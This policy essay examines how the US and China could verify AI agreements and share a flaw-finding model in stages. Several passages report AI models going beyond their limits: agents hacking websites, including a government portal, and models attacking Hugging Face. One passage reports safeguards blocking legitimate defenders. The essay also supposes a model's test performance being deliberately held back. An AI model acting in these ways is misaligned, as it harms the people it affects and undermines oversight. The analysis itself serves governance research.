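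A large training run spreads a model over many chips, which constantly exchange large amounts of data. Sending a chatbot's answers to users takes much less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

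Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe taps that would copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the work the operator had declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead put the taps where cables enter and leave the data centre. Their device would work as follows:

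1. It hashes everything that passes and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the full data.
2. It changes the timing of the traffic and rewrites unused parts of each message, where an operator might hide a secret signal.
3. Glass splitters give the operator a copy of whatever goes to the verifier, so that it can confirm that only hashes are leaving.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator produces the matching data in a secure facility, which replays the work.

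If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. But 0.1 per cent can be a lot of data, since a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second moves about 32,000 terabytes a month. A set of model weights that filled one terabyte would be only 0.003 per cent of that, and 3,200 checks would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any of it. Raising the chance to 96 per cent would take about 100,000 checks, which is practical only if computers do nearly all the work.

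Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they think a few engineers could build a demonstration model in months. The taps make it hard to get the result of a forbidden calculation out of the building, but they do not stop the calculation itself. This works only if inspectors have made sure there is no other cable or radio link.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

A more ambitious plan, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a small security processor next to every AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could report what the chip was doing, or block it from joining a training run above an agreed size. The governments could change the rules by software update if enough of them approved.

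Both governments would have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of building in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides develop a public design together, or that each side supply its own processor and the chip shut down if the two processors' outputs disagree.

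Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. That would be useful against someone who needed thousands of chips for a secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie say that a single sabotaged device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the same inspection would miss it 999 times in 1,000.

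### Inspectors, informants and spies

Scher and Thiergart's main practical point is that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If chips cannot reliably report their own location, inspectors can visit the data centre, count them, and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could start this at once, but they would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

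Inspectors can also be fooled. A 2026 American indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald accuses three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved filling a data centre with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, while the real ones were already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An inspector who only reads labels would not detect the dummies, so Avellar and Grunewald advise making sure that the machines work. They also advise checking visitors' credentials. Live video is cheaper than a visit, but a cheat might use AI to fake the pictures. They suggest asking staff during the call to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

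People who work on a secret project can reveal what no sensor would detect. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. A government can reduce the risk of being reported by choosing loyal staff and punishing informants, so an agreement would have to protect those who report. Baker and colleagues suggest a confidential channel limited to violations of the agreement, which would let a government keep its other secrets. An engineer in Beijing or California would still have to trust that protection before approaching foreign inspectors.

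Intelligence agencies can look for hidden facilities without permission. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to pass leads to an international inspectorate, as they do with nuclear weapons.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, combine these methods into six layers:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. taps on the connections between chips;
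3. sensors that measure power use and similar signs of activity, combined with partial re-running;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Each of the six layers is meant to be able, if fully developed, to verify an agreement by itself, with the others catching what it misses. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only one time in 64. In practice, some would fail together. Chips that a government had never registered would escape all three technical layers, and the other three would miss them one time in eight. A small and loyal staff would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

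The plan is for rules on thousands of chips used for months, and it rests on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, not a trial. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there has been much more research. The methods differ widely in how ready they are:

| Method | What exists | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Officials already use it for exports | Now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
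| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Soon, with little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Location by signal delay | A rudimentary H100 prototype | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Chip fingerprints | A test on 24 H200s | Unknown, since Tee and Happel want larger and hostile tests |
| Taps at the edge of a data centre | A design | Months for a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
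| Partial re-running by a rival | Research methods, but no shared data centre | Not until researchers solve several technical problems, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Tamper-resistant guarantees | Similar protection for other chips | Under two years for one version, Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |

The last estimate now looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists techniques that are not yet good enough for an international agreement, including hardware enforcement, on-chip measurement of computing and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained.

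### Small and hidden clusters

Sceptics doubt that anyone could find computing that a government wanted to hide. How serious this problem is depends mainly on where the limit is set. On the assumptions used above, a secret run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 80,000 H200s for a year, which would be hard to conceal. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate runs from 10²² operations and clusters from the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would fit in two servers and could perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, and no inspectorate could search every room that might hold two servers. Limits also become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a large run might be split among many sites with about 5,000 chips each.

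One proposal is to track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for buildings. This would work best for new chips. Smugglers have already taken many thousands of American chips into China, and Huawei makes its own, so inspectors would start without a reliable total, as would anyone trying to verify Russia's cuts in tactical warheads. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in the 1980s, when they visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. A practical agreement would therefore set limits high enough that a violation needs tens of thousands of chips, and use intelligence to look for undeclared ones.

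### Secrets and late warnings

Monitoring can also reveal too much, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter. Even summary reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubts, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access.

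In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Technical replies to this objection try to separate evidence of compliance from other information. The taps would give the verifier only hashes, and a flexHEG could enforce a rule inside the chip without reporting the details. Both designs are plausible, but no rival state has tried to defeat them. Daley calls it conjecture that the separation would hold if one did, and recommends joint tests before governments commit themselves.

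Detection may also come too late. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, they can report the violation but not undo it. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to make enough uranium for a bomb and schedule their visits accordingly. Nobody can yet predict AI progress that well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development and finds that it gets harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. For example, if a hidden cluster would need a year to catch up at the start of a pause, and its computing power doubles annually, two years later it would need only three months. Annual inspections would then be too infrequent. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains possible for just under 19 months. That figure depends on Gan's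 assumptions, but the finding that a pause gets harder to sustain as computing power grows is convincing.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose preventing violations with hardware that blocks forbidden calculations, but nobody has built such hardware for this purpose. Signal-delay checks could run every day without any new invention, and if chips stopped responding, the supplier could withhold the next stage while inspectors investigated. This would help detect chips that had been moved, but not forbidden calculations on chips that had stayed in place.

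### Would China cheat?

Some American analysts think even good verification would be pointless. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, assert that China wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They think American courts would make American companies follow the rules, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore them. They want the United States to deny China chips and other technology without any agreement.

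They support the claim about China's intentions with its record on trade agreements, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that it plans to break an AI agreement. They also say that verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. According to their note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this statement. The article does not examine the methods described here.

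Governments design verification for partners they expect to cheat, but detecting a violation may change nothing. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. Sensors cannot solve this problem, but a staged release can reduce it, because withholding the next lot takes much less resolve than threatening war or persuading other countries to impose sanctions.

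China also has reasons to distrust chip tracking. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors in the H20, and they will be suspicious of a chip that reports its location to an American company, even if it does nothing else. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster, however, told reporters that he would propose a stricter law next year, under which every advanced chip would have to check for a valid licence before going online. That would give Washington a strong means of enforcement, and it would also give Chinese companies a good reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips would not depend on American servers.

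The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, begin to work out where the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments.

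## Staging access to frontier AI models

A supplier either ships a chip or keeps it, but a developer can share information about a frontier model, or access to it, without handing it over. It can warn other governments about accidents, explain its safety methods, disclose test results, or let outsiders query the model on the developer's own computers. Any of these could be a stage in an exchange between the United States and China, though they differ greatly in how much the supplier can take back.

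### What can be released in parts

| Release | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can withdraw later |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Time to protect its own systems | Future warnings |
| Safety methods | Know-how for its own models | Help with later versions |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what the model can do | Future results |
| Hosted access with limits | Answers to permitted requests, up to a quota | The access, but not past answers |
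| Hosted access with fewer safeguards | Answers that the public version refuses to give | The access, but not past answers |
| Weights | The whole model | Only improved versions |

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. A score alone reveals little, but a detailed report can show a rival which abilities are achievable, and a list of requests that got past the safeguards shows how to get past them. A supplier can't take back safety methods once it has shared them, just as it can't take back the manufacturing know-how that worried the Defense Science Board.

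With hosted access, the developer can block dangerous requests with filters and loosen those filters for users it trusts. It can close an account in minutes but can't take back answers the model has already given, so the user keeps any working attack program the model has written.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Copying it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. The recipient can then pass copies to others and retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. If the supplier revoked the licence, a rival state would have no reason to delete the file.

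### How companies limit access now

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. It initially gave access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

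In September 2026, OpenAI set different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and cyber defence. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

The companies chose these users themselves, and no rival state was a party. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services since September 2025. A user who breaks the rules loses its account, and nobody has to decide whether a government has broken an agreement. The two programmes are good evidence that a developer can manage a list of named users and several levels of safeguards, but poor evidence about rivals, because Apple and Microsoft have commercial reasons to follow the rules.

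Safeguards can also block legitimate users. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports testimony to the UN Security Council by Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, about the attack on his company by OpenAI's models that summer. He said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open model from China. Delangue has a reason to tell this story, because Hugging Face distributes open models. It is still a useful warning for anyone planning to bargain with access to models, because the defenders found a substitute during the emergency.

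### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Two days before Xi's talks at the White House, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

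The two countries nevertheless agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the dialogue to meet again by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, and that analysts valued the new working groups even though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

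Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. The channel's usefulness depends on these details. If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into a Chinese power station's systems, Beijing would need to hear quickly, from someone it believed, that this was not an attack.

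In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

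After the Americans got home, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he gave no content or date for them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

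The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement first as humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then as AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult under either version, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a second also counts as "involved".

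None of these accounts contains a definition, a reporting threshold or a check, and none confirms that the exchange of testing practices took place. The two governments have agreed to have a channel and keep talking, but neither has made its next step conditional on the other's actions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

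### Proposals for going further

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a sequence to the Security Council in September. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, the last step in his sequence. That is probably the easier order, because a warning is useful to the recipient even if neither side can yet inspect anything.

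The most detailed route comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An appendix describes six stages by which the United States and China might get there:

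1. The two leaders issue a declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
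4. The full agreement takes effect, with other countries as members.
5. Governments use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build it.

Scher and colleagues say their scenario is hypothetical, not a recommendation. To work as a staged exchange, it would need to specify what completes a stage, how long a stage may take, and what one country may do if the other falls behind. The two sides mostly take the same steps in parallel, so neither gives anything in exchange for what the other does.

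The second stage is the part most worth borrowing. The annual reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Even under the full agreement, a country would need the owner's permission to use a model it had not trained.

Another weakness of the draft agreement is that the United States and China could each block challenge inspections of their own sites. An inspection would need the consensus of an executive council, and the two countries would be its first members. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and giving them all the information that the agreement's technical body collects. Each country would then know what the other had refused to show, but would still have to decide how to respond.

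### Research that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which safety research the United States and China could work on together. Cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. These risks vary by research topic. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers made chatbots better behaved but also more useful, so a rival that learned the technique for safety's sake would also have gained a better product. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons can reveal what a government knows about such weapons.

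Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas and find that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation: shared protocols and ways to verify commitments. This seems right, especially for verification, where secrecy has little value because neither country would accept a method it didn't understand. A protocol for reporting accidents or running a test also does little to make a model more capable. However, they compare only the risks of cooperating in each area and leave the benefits to later work.

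The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good Cold War precedent for work on verification. American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare methods for estimating its size. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify treaties they had signed in the 1970s but not yet ratified.

People who favour sharing AI safety methods more often cite permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The best-known evidence is a public speech in December 1962, in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar. He disclosed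 that the locks existed and roughly what they did, which is much less than giving a rival blueprints or hardware. It worked as a gesture because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

The United States was less willing to share technology that was harder to separate from the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share the locks with China in the early 1990s, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The same fear later limited American help to Pakistan, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch". The precedent therefore supports sharing the general idea of a safety method much more than it supports installing one country's safety technology in the other's AI systems, particularly given China's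 suspicions about Nvidia's chips.

### A plan for a model that finds software flaws

Suppose an American company has a model that finds software flaws better than any Chinese model. China wants to protect its hospitals and power companies, and the United States wants early warning of dangerous Chinese models. Both countries rely on much of the same open-source software, which anyone may read and volunteers or companies maintain. Each government appoints half the engineers on a panel, and the chair comes from a third country.

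| Stage | Supplier's release | Reciprocal step | Verifier | Breach signal | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warnings | Notice to Beijing within 24 hours of learning that an American AI system has broken into Chinese computers | The same notice to Washington | Each government, from intrusions it detects itself | A victim finds an intrusion that the other side had known about and kept quiet | An unexplained silence delays stage 2, but warnings continue |
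| 2. Test results | The model's score on an agreed test | Scores for China's strongest models before their developers publish the weights | The panel, which repeats the tests | A model does much better than its developer reported | No stage 3 until the panel has retested it |
| 3. Repairs | The company searches ten programs chosen by China and reports the flaws to their maintainers | Chinese developers wait 90 days before publishing the weights of any model above an agreed score | The panel, which tests newly published models | A developer publishes such a model early | Searches stop until the panel confirms a new waiting period |
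| 4. Access | Twenty named Chinese defenders may each send the hosted model 100 requests a day for 60 days | They report every confirmed flaw to the maintainers within seven days | The panel, which compares the company's logs with the maintainers' records | Missing reports, or requests about other software | The company suspends the user that day, and a second adverse finding by the panel ends the stage |

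The first stage needs a definition of an incident, which could be any case in which an AI system takes control of a computer in the other country without permission, whether or not its developer intended it. A country would breach the agreement by failing to report an incident, not by having one. Scher and colleagues suggest a useful timetable for disputes, with 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The supplier should not punish a late warning by stopping its own warnings, since both countries would then be more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States could start giving warnings on its own, as Osgood advised, because a warning about an American accident gives away no lasting advantage.

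For the second stage, the panel could collect 200 flaws that maintainers have already repaired, so that the test reveals nothing an attacker could use against up-to-date software. The flaws would have to be newer than the model's training data, because the data might otherwise include the answers. If a Chinese developer reports that its model finds 50 per cent of them and the panel measures 65 per cent on another 200 of similar difficulty, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have deliberately limited the model's performance during the first test, or other people may have improved the model since, so the panel would have to retest the original version before calling this a breach.

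The third stage gives China the benefits of the model without handing over the model itself. It also includes a 90-day wait before Chinese companies publish their weights, as they often do. The United States has good reason to want this, because the wait would give defenders in both countries time to make repairs. The panel can easily see whether a company has published a model, but not whether it has privately given a copy to the Chinese army, which the plan would not prevent.

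The defenders in stage 4 may ask only about the open-source programs on an agreed list, because the American company would see everything they typed, and no Chinese power company should send its private code to a computer in the United States. If the logs show that the model identified 300 confirmed flaws and the maintainers received only 240 reports, the panel asks about the other 60. The American company also has to supply the promised quota, and the panel would record any day it did not.

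### How quickly the leverage disappears

How long the plan can work depends on how soon China has an equivalent model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

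If each stage takes two months, the number of stages that the parties can complete before China has an equivalent model is the lag divided by two, rounded down:

| Lag | Calculation | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 ÷ 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 ÷ 2 | 3 |
| 7 months | 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 | 3 |

If the parties began the plan only when the model was ready, they would never complete stage 4. Warnings and tests don't depend on any particular model, so the parties should carry out those first two stages in advance and use the model's short lead for repairs and access.

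The supplier's leverage also shrinks during the exchange. Suppose each month of using a better model than its own is worth 1 to the recipient, the lag is six months, and each stage lasts two months. The remaining access is worth 6 at the start, 4 after one stage and 2 after two. A recipient that would lose 3 by taking a reciprocal step has reason to take it in the first or second stage, but not in the third. The supplier should therefore ask early for the step that the recipient would lose the most by taking. This conflicts with Hua and Watson's advice to start small, which assumes that the relationship stays valuable while trust grows.

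The supplier could avoid the conflict by promising access to the company's best current model instead of one named model. If the company produces a better model every four months and China's lag stays at six months, China will always be between two and six months from having an equivalent. A recipient that cheats would also lose access to later models. The supplier would have to be willing to make such a long commitment and would have to keep its lead.

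The lag is a rough guide. Both estimates compare general scores on public tests, and a Chinese model could be better or worse at finding software flaws than those scores suggest. Developers also use models privately before release, so public scores can misstate the gap. The estimates describe the past, and a theft of weights could suddenly close the gap. A recipient may also not need an equivalent model. Hugging Face, for example, found an open Chinese model good enough. However, China is short of chips, and a country with an equal model may not be able to run it for every hospital that needs it. Hosted access would therefore keep some value even after the country had caught up.

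### Objections

Opponents of sharing point out that attackers can use the same tools as defenders. Anyone who reads a report of a flaw knows where to break in until the flaw is repaired. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so Washington would have to assume that the Chinese state might learn of anything the defenders found. Beijing has the same worry about the United States, whose intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. Bessent argues that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

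The best reply is to control the order in which people learn of a flaw. In stage 3 the maintainers hear first, and China benefits from the repair. Stage 4 is riskier because a defender could pass on a flaw during the seven days allowed for reporting it, so the supplier could reasonably stop at stage 3. Bessent's argument is strongest while the American lead is long. If the lead is six months, refusing all cooperation protects American systems from an equivalent Chinese model for about six months, whereas repairing a flaw gives everyone who installs the update lasting protection against it.

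A second danger is that the recipient will use the answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The quota in stage 4 would allow 20 × 100 × 60, or 120,000 exchanges. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, but it could still matter, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, and evidently considered even that number a concern. The supplier could reduce the danger further by returning only the location of each flaw and a suggested repair, without the reasoning behind them, from which rivals learn most. Some of the skill would still leak, and the supplier should count that among the drawbacks of stage 4.

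The last objection is that neither government may be able to make its companies comply. American developers could refuse to take part, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, which suggests that a company can't always control even its own models. Dodge and Hochberg would add that Beijing might let Chinese companies ignore the rules. The plan can deal with some of this by making the companies sign it too, and by asking governments only for things they can do, such as passing on a warning within 24 hours. The searches also stop if a Chinese developer publishes early, whether Beijing was unwilling or unable to prevent it, which gives Beijing a reason to find out what its companies are doing. But if an American company withdraws, Washington has no model of its own to replace the company's, so it should have a contract with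 the company before it promises Beijing anything.
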